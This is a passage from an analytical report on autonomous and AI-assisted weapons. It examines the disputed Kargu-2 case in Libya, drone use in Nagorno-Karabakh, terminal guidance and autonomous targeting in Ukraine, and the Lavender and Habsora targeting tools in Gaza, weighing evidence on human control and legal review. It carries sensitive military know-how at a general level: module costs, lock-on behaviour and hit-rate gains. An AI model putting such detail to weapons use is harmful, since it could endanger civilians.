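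By 2025, academic writing was treating the claim as background. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Panel for "one of the first documented cases" of weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. It also misdates the attack to 2021, the year of the report. Because the paper cites a UN source, its readers have no reason to suspect how little evidence supports the claim.

Later reports have placed the first such killing in a different war. In June 2026 New Scientist ran an article headlined *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), about a reported Ukrainian test two years earlier. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, said that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people. Neither description would make sense if Libya were an established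 case. The Ukrainian report also still needs confirmation, so a later case could replace it as the first.

### Four drones over Nagorno-Karabakh

The autumn 2020 war lasted 44 days, and only Azerbaijan used armed drones. The table covers the four best-known types and the division of work that their makers generally describe. It does not show which settings Azerbaijani crews chose.

| Drone | Maker | What it can do by itself | What a person does |
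|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Baykar, Turkey | Fly a planned route, take off and land | Watches the video, picks the target and fires a guided munition |
| Harop | Israel Aerospace Industries | Circle for hours; home in on radar signals | Normally picks the target on video, and can break off the dive |
| Orbiter 1K | Aeronautics, Israel | Search a set area and attack what it finds, according to its maker's advertising | Can pick the target on video |
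| SkyStriker | Elbit Systems, Israel | Fly to a chosen target and dive on it | Chooses the target and can call off the attack |

Elbit presents the SkyStriker as having something close to onboard terminal guidance. The Harop and the Orbiter 1K are harder to classify. The Harop selects its own target, as the Harpy does, when it homes in on whatever radar it detects, but not when an operator controls it. The Orbiter 1K raises the same problem as the Kargu-2. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes governments and manufacturers as often vague about whether anyone has used these modes in combat.

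The little that is known about particular attacks suggests that people were making the decisions. In *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, the military analyst Eado Hecht (2022) describes how Azerbaijan destroyed an Armenian Tor, a mobile air-defence system. A drone watched the Tor from a safe distance until its crew folded the antenna and drove it into a garage, where several loitering munitions hit it. By then, a weapon searching for the Tor on its own would have had no radar signal to follow and could not have recognised the vehicle by its shape. So someone presumably waited until the Tor could not defend itself and then sent the munitions to that spot.

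Hecht also mentions a report that jamming brought down nine Azerbaijani drones after they flew too close to a Russian base in Armenia. If the report is right, they still depended on signals from a pilot or from navigation satellites. This evidence does not rule out autonomous attacks elsewhere in the war, particularly against radars.

### What the strike videos can show

Many commentators concluded that drones had won the war almost by themselves. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile-defence expert, called the war "the first postmodern conflict". Hecht tested such claims against photographs and videos of destroyed equipment gathered by Oryx, a team of researchers who try to establish what destroyed each item.

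The collection contains 563 items of Armenian equipment that drones certainly destroyed, about 13 for each day of the war. These make up 75 per cent of the photographed losses. The photographs cover nearly 60 per cent of what Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed his forces had destroyed, so the proven drone kills come to almost 45 per cent of his total. Under Hecht's more generous assumption that drones caused 75 per cent of all the losses Aliyev claimed, they destroyed about 22 items a day.

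The true share is uncertain. A drone films what it hits, whereas an artillery shell leaves no video unless something else records the strike, so drones probably account for a larger share of photographed losses than of all losses. But Hecht thinks drones probably destroyed most of the trucks, including many without footage, because the trucks were too far behind the front for artillery to be a likely cause. So 45 per cent could be too low and 75 per cent too high. Both figures also depend on comparing photographs with a total that a government at war announced about itself.

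Azerbaijan's revisions gave good reason to distrust its numbers. Its defence ministry had claimed 61 air-defence targets by 7 October, but two days later it cut that total to 27 and its count of tanks and other armoured vehicles from 275 to 232. Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones but offered no evidence.

Azerbaijan's videos are even less useful for judging accuracy, because they show only successes. If 60 loitering munitions hit their targets, the ministry could publish the same 60 videos whether its crews had launched 100 or 600. A ministry that edits out misses is also unlikely to publish a strike on the wrong vehicle or on a civilian. This missing information matters more for oversight than the number of wrecked tanks, because the case for letting software do more of the targeting depends on how often it makes mistakes.

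The footage is also an unreliable guide to which drone made a strike. TB2s filmed most of it, but Hecht notes that some of these videos show loitering munitions hitting the target while the TB2 films. Viewers who credit the TB2 with every strike it recorded will overrate it and overlook the loitering munitions, the one part of the operation that might have been autonomous.

Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have had the same success without its drones. But at least 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, against nearly 4,000 Armenian dead and missing, which suggests that the drones did not make victory easy. Armenia's air defences were also unusually weak against this kind of attack. Most of its systems were old. Some had a shorter range than the TB2's missiles, and others could not detect an aircraft as small as the TB2. Only the Tors posed a real threat to the drones, and Armenia apparently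 had about six of them for a large, mountainous front.

### Two weak precedents

There is an explicit claim that weapons operated autonomously in Libya, but almost no proof. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh left plenty of footage and little sign that drones chose their own targets. The table applies the five questions about norm-setting to both wars.

| Question | Libya | Nagorno-Karabakh |
|---|---|---|
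| Was the use repeated? | The Kargu-2 flew several times; no attack without an operator's choice has confirmation | Hundreds of drone strikes; no reliable count of any in which the drone chose the target |
| Did the user justify it publicly? | No: Turkey and STM denied autonomous attacks | Azerbaijan advertised the strikes as successes, without defending machine selection |
| Did other states protest? | Campaigners did; the record for governments is unclear | Canada objected to the use of its technology, not to autonomy |
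| Did others imitate it? | No clear case based on autonomous attack | Possibly for piloted drones, since TB2 sales grew later |
| Did anyone write it into rules? | The UN report supplied a label, not a rule | No clear case involving machine selection |

The press reports and commentaries on Libya record Turkish denials and campaigners' appeals, but no objection from another government to the machine's role. Governments could have objected without journalists noticing, either in the Security Council's sanctions committee, which received the Panel's report, or in the Geneva talks. Even if none did, their silence would be weak evidence that they accepted the machine's use, because the claim rested on two ambiguous sentences and Turkey had denied it.

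Canada reacted more concretely to the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2021 it suspended sales of advanced drone technology to Turkey, which it accused of using Canadian equipment to help Azerbaijan, The EurAsian Times reported. The suspension had a commercial cost, but Canada was protesting where the equipment went.

If Azerbaijan copied anything from Libya, it was more likely the use of piloted drones, with a person choosing the target. Turkey used TB2s in Libya in the first half of 2020. According to Hecht, the only change Azerbaijan made between a skirmish with Armenia that July and the war in September was to add the TB2. The timing fits the idea that Azerbaijan was copying a success, although Hecht cites no Azerbaijani official who gave that as the reason. Azerbaijan cannot have got the idea of using Israeli loitering munitions from Libya, because it had been using them since 2016.

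If Libya affected the norm in 2021, it probably strengthened the expectation that a person approves each attack. Demir and Güleryüz said that a person makes the decision, rather than defending autonomous attacks as lawful and useful. Güleryüz added that STM believed, on ethical grounds, that a human should be "in the loop".

STM (2025) released a video at an Istanbul arms fair in which six Kargus detect a mock enemy vehicle and a group of mock personnel, then split automatically so that three drones dive on each. In an STM announcement about using a new Kargu against small enemy drones, Güleryüz described the model, which homes in on radio signals, as "fully autonomous". The demonstration proves nothing about Libya in 2020, and a person may still have authorised the attack in the video. But in 2021 the company had answered a report of autonomous attacks on people with a denial, and by 2025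 it was trying to attract customers with a simulated attack on people in which the drones divided up the targets themselves.

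## Ukraine: how weapons are tested and changed at the front

Ukrainian drone makers have let journalists and researchers watch their targeting software, so outsiders know much more about it than about the Kargu-2's. Most of this software steers a drone towards a target a pilot has already chosen. In December 2026, however, an adviser to Ukraine's president described Russian drones over Kyiv that picked their own targets after jamming disrupted their guidance. Engineers on both sides developed these capabilities by solving one practical problem after another, which is roughly how Bode and Huelss expect a norm to form.

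### From a lost signal to a new version

A jammer drowns the radio link between a first-person-view (FPV) drone and its pilot in noise. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, looked at how soldiers and companies respond, using dozens of interviews, in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Her cases fit together into a cycle:

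1. The link breaks. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose a drone just before impact. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too.
2. Units report the failure. In 2022 Russian jamming defeated the X2, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, because it used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times by 2024 to learn what soldiers needed.
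3. Engineers change the software. Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone. Its engineers then update every sensor remotely.
4. The new version goes to the front. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven jammers on a range. Ukrainian forces then flew it deep into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery for their rocket artillery to hit. The second half of the test was a real attack.
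5. The enemy adapts, and the cycle starts again. An opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software harder to copy.

A new version can fly within weeks if only the software changes, but hardware changes take longer. Fitting one Ukrainian targeting module to a new drone model takes several weeks to a month, and Skydio's visits for the X2's successor took place over two years.

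The Ukrainian state tries to speed up the cycle through Brave1, a scheme it launched in 2023. Brave1 gives grants to defence start-ups, helps them test prototypes and puts them in touch with military units. Units also earn points for hits they can confirm on video, and they spend the points on drones in Brave1's online market. A design that works can therefore get funding without a general first writing a requirement for it. But a crew earns no points for calling off a doubtful strike.

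Engineers can counter jamming without making drones more autonomous. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrival in 2024 of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable restricts where the drone can fly, but it lets the pilot stay in control until impact.

### What happens after the pilot lets go

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its Lupynis drone for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot flew the drone towards a car that an employee was driving. He selected the car and, once the software had locked on, let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the car by itself.

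Lupynis, an onboard terminal guidance software, flies the drone for about the last 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on to the target before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer. A Fourth Law module that CSIS examined costs $50 to $100. One of its algorithms tracks the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves.

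A person still chooses the target, but has less control afterwards. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot can slightly adjust the drone's aim after locking on, as long as the link works. If the link fails, which is the situation armies buy this software for, the drone continues towards the target, and a pilot who then notices a child beside the target may be unable to do anything.

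An autonomous weapon system is given a type of target and an area instead of one particular truck, but it could use nearly all the same parts as a drone whose operator picks the target. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that the usual add-on is a module with a chip and sometimes a camera, which handles navigation and target recognition. The Ukrainian ZIR module can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from 1 km away. According to Bondar's study, operators can also upload a mission to find and destroy targets inside a set zone without radio contact. A drone that did this in combat would be an autonomous weapon system, although the same study concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. Switching from operator-chosen targets to autonomous targeting may take only new software and a different order from a commander.

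### The arithmetic of a hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, and one drone's result does not affect the next, the average number of drones needed per hit would fall from about 5–10 to about 1.25–1.4.

| Control of the final approach | Hit rate | Expected drones per hit |
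|---|---|---|
| Manual, typical missions | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

At the midpoint hit rates of 15 per cent without the software and 75 per cent with it, an army needs 6.7 and 1.3 drones per hit respectively. This fivefold improvement is larger than the study's summary of "three to four times", which fits only the upper end of the range of manual hit rates. Highly skilled pilots improve much less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

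Armies want the module because it lowers the cost of each hit. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, each hit costs about $3,300 without the module and $800 with it. The module would save money at any price below $2,000.

These hit rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies, some of which sell the software, rather than from a published flight log. The rates would be higher if they counted only drones that got close enough to lock on. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may damage a tank without destroying it. The figures also don't show how often pilots misidentified the target, because an accurate strike on a farmer's van would still count as a hit.

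### Millions of drones and hours of video

Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million FPV drones. President Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types that year. Both figures are wartime government claims. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of its output, so remote control was still the norm. AI software has since spread, and NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were flying the Lupynis, an AI-enhanced drone, by October 2026.

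Drone flights also produce video for training AI. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours since 2022. At 30 frames a second, that is about 216 billion images. Far fewer are useful for training, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and reconnaissance drones spend much of their time over empty fields.

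Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available AI models on combat data (Breaking Defense, 2025). A defence ministry team called Avengers, which began as a group of volunteers, set common rules for labelling the footage. It keeps separate images for testing, such as a tank in different colours, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Approved companies can use a ministry-controlled system to train their software on footage that matches their own cameras and flying height.

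Such footage can teach a model what a tank looks like from above in snow and how to keep following it when it turns. But it can't show whether a van is carrying ammunition or a family if the van would look the same either way. The Russian state outlet RT reported in September 2026 that Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser who later described the drones over Kyiv, had said Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon (Skubei, *Russia has long used such technologies*). Recognising the weapon would not help in the case Nasu raised, where a fighter is surrendering or badly hurt but still has his weapon.

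Collecting more of the same footage would not solve this. Few videos are likely to show a surrender, and people would have to label those that do. Footage from the front also comes mostly from places that many civilians have left. A model trained on this footage may do badly over a city, where most of the people and vehicles it detects are civilian.

### How far autonomy had gone by December 2026

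According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Ukraine claimed in 2023 that it was already using autonomous drones without human oversight. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets. Yet reporting up to the end of 2025 found no weapon that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target unaided. Bondar said much the same in Nover's interview, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues found that people still controlled lethal decisions and that armies used small teams of people and machines instead of true swarms.

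In *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, Dubow (2026) claims that a Russian drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. No second account has confirmed that the drone chose the targets itself.

The best-documented case is the series of daytime attacks on Kyiv in early December. Ukraine jams both satellite navigation and radio control over the city. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov said this stops ordinary Shahed drones but not autonomous ones. On 2 December he said jamming was forcing Russian drones to select targets with their onboard systems, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

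He gave more detail in a Financial Times article, which the news site vlasti.net summarised (*Russia increasingly strikes Kyiv with drones that detect targets*, 2026). Under the standard program, a jammed drone keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while under another it strikes wherever it is. On 3 December one jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people, and another drone killed one person in a block of flats.

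These strikes fit Beskrestnov's account but do not prove it. A drone might also hit a shopping centre because someone chose the building, or because air defences had damaged the drone. Russian operators still steer some long-range drones by hand. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian attack drones that carry cameras and can relay signals for one another over mesh networks. A distant operator may therefore be watching live video of Kyiv and choosing what to hit.

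The phrase "autonomous guidance" can mean at least three things. A drone may navigate without satellites, use a picture to home in on a building that a person chose before launch, or search for anything that matches a category. Only a drone that does the last of these is an autonomous weapon. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia has drones that can navigate without satellites and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. They use cheap parts, including computers that cost about $100. It is fairly likely that some of the drones over Kyiv searched for targets by category, but nobody has published the software or flight records of a particular drone to show it.

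Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who argues that Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. In his account, Russia attacks in daylight because its drones' cameras work better then, and it learns where the drones landed from videos that residents post online. If he is right, Russia is running the frontline testing cycle in a city. But Luzghin infers this purpose from the timing and the type of drone, and daytime attacks also frighten more people, which could be another reason for the timing.

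Other new machines are less autonomous than they sound. According to Kryzhanivska, Ukraine said in October that Russia's new Koshchei reconnaissance drone had AI and could avoid obstacles. A drone can do that without being able to choose targets. In November, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots, but the number of robots doesn't show how autonomous they were. When Ukraine first attacked using only robots and drones, in December 2024, people operated them all remotely.

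Full autonomy may become routine first in interceptor drones. The Fourth Law has planned sentry drones that would watch the sky above a trench, take off by themselves and ram incoming FPV drones. Their targets would have no crew, and soldiers have only seconds to react, so this use resembles the air defence that states already tolerate. The main danger is that a sentry drone might mistake something else in the sky for its target.

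It is harder to tell which side is ahead. Skubei reported that Beskrestnov said Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a large scale. RT has good reason to repeat such an admission, but Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, had little reason to invent it unless he wanted more money for Ukrainian programmes. ZN.ua's *Putin's military machine is faltering in the drone era* covers a Financial Times article that described Russia as too slow to adapt to Ukraine's drones. Both accounts could be right, since Ukraine can lead in drones generally and trail in AI drones.

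### Human control as policy, autonomy as goal

Ukraine's commitment to human control is more a practice than a written rule. Officials and companies told CSIS that people decide whether to attack and can override the software. But as of 2025, Ukraine had not defined an autonomous weapon system in law or policy, and its forces often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned".

Officials have also been open about wanting more autonomy. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Bondar found that commanders wanted as much autonomy as possible wherever it helped, with people making only the decisions about attacks. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy sounds more worried and has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, NPR reported.

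The policy and the goal are compatible if "full autonomy" covers only the flying. They conflict in The Fourth Law's longer-term plan, in which a pilot launches the drone and marks a point on a map, and the drone flies there, drops a bomb and returns in radio silence. The pilot would approve a place in advance, and nobody could check the target when the drone arrived. If the reported Ukrainian test in 2024 happened as described, it went further than this plan, because drones killed soldiers without a person choosing them.

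### The argument from necessity

Ukraine has a strong case for needing this technology. It is defending itself against a larger army that can sustain heavier losses, and Russian jamming cuts off the remote control that would keep a pilot in charge. CSIS calls replacing people with machines "an existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, treats the issue as a balance between survival, autonomy and ethics. If Ukraine waited for a treaty, its soldiers would suffer the consequences.

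Critics can accept all of this and still object to letting a drone choose its own target. The law of war binds defender and attacker equally, so a just cause does not loosen the rules on distinction or precautions. The hit rates are also a much stronger argument for terminal guidance than for autonomous target selection. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent with terminal guidance saves more than five drones per hit, while an autonomous weapon that never missed could save only another third of a drone. Fibre-optic cable also gets around jamming while keeping the pilot in control.

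A supporter of autonomy would answer that the number of drones used per hit is the wrong measure, because a weapon that needs no pilot lets a few people launch hundreds at once and works at distances where the control link fails before anyone can see a target. This is a good argument for a country short of soldiers, but it applies equally to Russia. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the war as an example of this kind of competitive pressure. Both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones while governments were discussing limits. If Beskrestnov is right, the result in Kyiv is that successfully jamming a drone can send it into whatever its software finds next.

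### Can a legal review keep up?

Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them to legally review new weapons. In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and 33 ground robots for military use, or more than four a week. States rarely publish their legal reviews, so outsiders can't tell how carefully lawyers examined each one, or whether they did at all. The same targeting module may go into dozens of different drones and get new software every few weeks.

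Most updates should not need legal review. A new radio frequency, for example, does not change what the drone attacks. An update does need a new review if it adds people to the list of targets, removes the pilot's final confirmation or changes what the drone does when it loses contact. The second program that Beskrestnov described, which makes a jammed drone strike wherever it is, should fail any review under the rule of distinction.

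The Avengers' separate test images suggest a way to speed up reviews. Lawyers and engineers could agree on a fixed set of difficult cases, including ambulances, civilians on bicycles and soldiers with their hands up, and require every new version of the software to pass before it flies. Testing would take hours instead of months. It would catch only mistakes in the kinds of cases somebody had thought to include, but it would give investigators a record of what the army knew about the software before using it.

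### The five questions

The answers differ so much between terminal guidance and autonomous target selection that a single verdict on "AI drones in Ukraine" would be misleading.

| Question | Terminal guidance | Weapon selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use repeated? | Yes, by many units on both sides | Probably by Russia in late 2026; earlier cases are uncertain |
| Did the user justify it publicly? | Yes: Ukrainians defend it as effective and say a person picks the target | Ukraine claimed such use in 2023; neither side has made a clear legal case for it |
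| Did other states protest? | No clear protest about the software | Protests about strikes, but not clearly about the machine's role |
| Did others imitate it? | Both sides use it, but jamming gave each the same reason | No case yet that names this war as the reason |
| Did anyone write it into rules? | Ukraine has set up procedures for buying the modules | No known rule permits it, and Ukraine had not defined it as of 2025 |

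Terminal guidance is becoming normal, at least for these two armies. That makes it normal for a person to choose the target and then possibly be unable to stop the attack. Governments could come to accept this as human control in the silent way that Bode and Huelss describe.

Foreign reactions are very weak evidence of attitudes to autonomous target selection. Germany summoned the Russian ambassador after a drone damaged its embassy in Kyiv on 2 December, but it would presumably have done the same if a pilot had aimed the drone. The tone of the Russian response is more informative. Turkey and STM denied the Kargu-2 claim in 2021, but when a Ukrainian official said in 2026 that Russia had drones that select their own targets, RT published experts who praised the achievement and expected AI drones to become an ordinary part of the army.

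## Gaza: AI-assisted target selection and human approval

Israel's best-known targeting software in Gaza suggested buildings and people as targets but did not fire weapons. Officers decided what to bomb, and accounts differ on how much they checked first. One intelligence officer says he spent about 20 seconds on each person, while the Israeli military says an analyst examines every target.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not distinguish fighters from civilians.

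### What the tools take in and produce

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", combines large amounts of intelligence to suggest buildings and other physical objects that an armed group may be using. The Israeli military first used it in an operation in 2021. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that before Habsora Israel had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that now "the machine produced 100 targets in one day".

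+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers then chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably uses "positive-unlabelled learning". Programmers start with a group of people they already believe are militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The software finds features that the first group shares and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Such features might include belonging to a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses, judging by a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch inferred the method from a 2023 presentation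 by another Unit 8200 officer about a tool that it believes was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

| Tool | Takes in | Produces | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habsora | Intercepted communications, satellite images and other intelligence | Suggested buildings and sites | Deciding whether the site is a military objective |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most residents | A rating for each person, according to officers; cross-referenced records, according to the military | Deciding whether the person is a fighter |
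| "Where's Daddy?" | Phone locations | An alert when a listed person reaches a place, often home | Deciding whether and how to attack there |
| Civilian-presence model | Phone signals and prewar population figures | An estimate of how many residents remain in an area | Deciding whether the expected harm is acceptable |

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes a longer process. An analyst examines the software's suggestion and the intelligence behind it, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. A commander then weighs the military advantage against the expected civilian harm and decides whether to strike. The IDF says neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. It last updated this account in October 2026.

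These are decision-support systems by both the officers' account and the IDF's. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, agrees that they are not autonomous weapon systems.

### Testimony, denials and later investigations

According to +972 Magazine, officers used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its results by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. After that, the officers said, they had to treat its output almost as an order. For suspected junior militants, they checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice. An officer the magazine calls B. said each check took him 20 seconds and that he did dozens a day. A strike still needed an assessment of civilian harm.

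The officers disagree about dates. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would mean it ended about when the army approved the use of Lavender's lists. Another said the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. At least one of them is probably misremembering, or saw only his own unit's part of the campaign.

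The Guardian covered the same claims, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper, so its coverage does not independently confirm them.

The Guardian published the IDF's full reply as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had cleared for attack. It also said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which Unit 8200's head of data science described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". He did support the IDF on another point, stressing that people make the final decisions.

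The fullest later investigation was *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in The New York Times. It drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The soldiers described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the IDF's description than to +972's. But at least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

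Most likely, the IDF had a rule requiring independent checks, and some units ignored it during the first weeks. It is not known how many did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test any of these claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

### How the data can mislead

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If so, the software would have looked for people who communicated like rescue workers or like fighters.

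Some of the features are also poor evidence that someone is a militant. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde note that journalists and human rights activists change phones often too. So do people who have fled bombing and borrow any phone they can find to reach their families. A feature that identified militants reasonably well in peacetime would therefore become less reliable as the war went on.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. Checking for a male voice could not catch any of these mistakes.

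Estimates of civilian harm had different faults. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, and its population figures matched a census about ten years old. According to Kingsley, officers used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left an area, then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate. If 40 people lived in a building before the war and 80 per cent of the neighbourhood has left, the estimate would be eight people, but there may be 50 if relatives from elsewhere have moved in.

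The estimate could also be out of date. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. The IDF did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model but said its methods follow the law. It also says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies the data.

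### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

B. told +972 that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and reported spending about 20 seconds on each identification. The sample +972 described suggested that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

If all three figures applied to the same list, it would contain an expected 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 false identifications. Checking every name would take 37,000 × 20 = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days would finish in under three days. At half an hour per name, a figure chosen only for comparison, they would need 231 working days.

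The error rate is the least certain of the three. If the sample had 300 names, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate also applies only to the threshold in force when staff took the sample. B. said that the number of people marked changed with the threshold, and that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" added police and civil defence workers. Since 37,000 was the peak, the error rate then was probably above 10 per cent.

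Hamas's size is another reason to doubt that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. +972 reported in 2023 that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. If 90 per cent of Lavender's 37,000 identifications were right, it had found 33,300 militants, more than the whole of Hamas by that estimate. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had missed hardly anyone.

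When the staff checked for mistakes, they looked at whether the person was affiliated with Hamas. The legal test is whether someone belongs to its armed wing or is taking a direct part in the fighting. The staff could therefore count a clerk in a Hamas ministry as correctly identified even if the clerk was not a lawful target.

The 3,700 figure estimates how many people Lavender wrongly marked, not how many died. There is no evidence that the army attacked everyone Lavender marked, and some analysts may have caught mistakes. The figure also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified fighters. The IDF denies that a kill list existed, so by its account there was no list of 37,000 targets to apply the error rate to.

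B.'s workload suggests that lack of time was not the whole problem. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so he could have spent longer on each name unless other tasks filled the rest of his shift. More time would not have helped much if he only had to establish that the voice was a man's.

### Automation bias or orders?

The usual explanation for this kind of approval is automation bias. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs even when other evidence contradicted them. It expects the problem to worsen when officers are under pressure to produce many targets quickly.

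In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that lawyers often assume automation bias in targeting without testing for it. He and two colleagues ran an experiment in which people decided whether to approve strikes, and found no automation bias. People in the experiment approved a strike more readily if an intelligence officer, rather than software, had supplied the information, and the gap was larger when many civilians might die. Giving participants more detail removed the difference.

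Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations. People in an experiment also don't have superiors demanding more targets, but B. said of his superiors, "They really shouted at us."

The experiment suggests a different reading of the testimony. The officers say their superiors tested a sample of Lavender's identifications, accepted that one in ten would be wrong, and dropped the requirement for further checks. On this account, the officers did not gradually slip into trusting the system. Training and better screens can reduce automation bias, but they won't help an officer ordered to accept the output.

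### What came from the software and what came from policy

Commanders set the rules for what officers could do with a suggested target. The table lists what officers told +972 and The New York Times alongside the IDF's replies.

| Decision | What officers reported | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians a strike may endanger | Up to 20, even for a junior fighter; the limit was usually between zero and five in earlier wars | Its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, but it assesses each strike individually |
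| Threshold for a target | Officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days with too few targets | Lavender is a database, and a listing alone can't make someone a target |
| Pace | The army encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets a day | An analyst examines every target and a commander decides |
| Munition | Unguided bombs for junior fighters, to save guided ones | Such bombs are standard, aircraft systems aim them precisely, and most of its munitions are guided |
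| Place | Fighters' homes, often at night | It rejects the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home |

An army could use the same software and set every one of these differently. The law doesn't forbid attacking a fighter at home, but the expected harm to his family must be proportionate to the anticipated military advantage.

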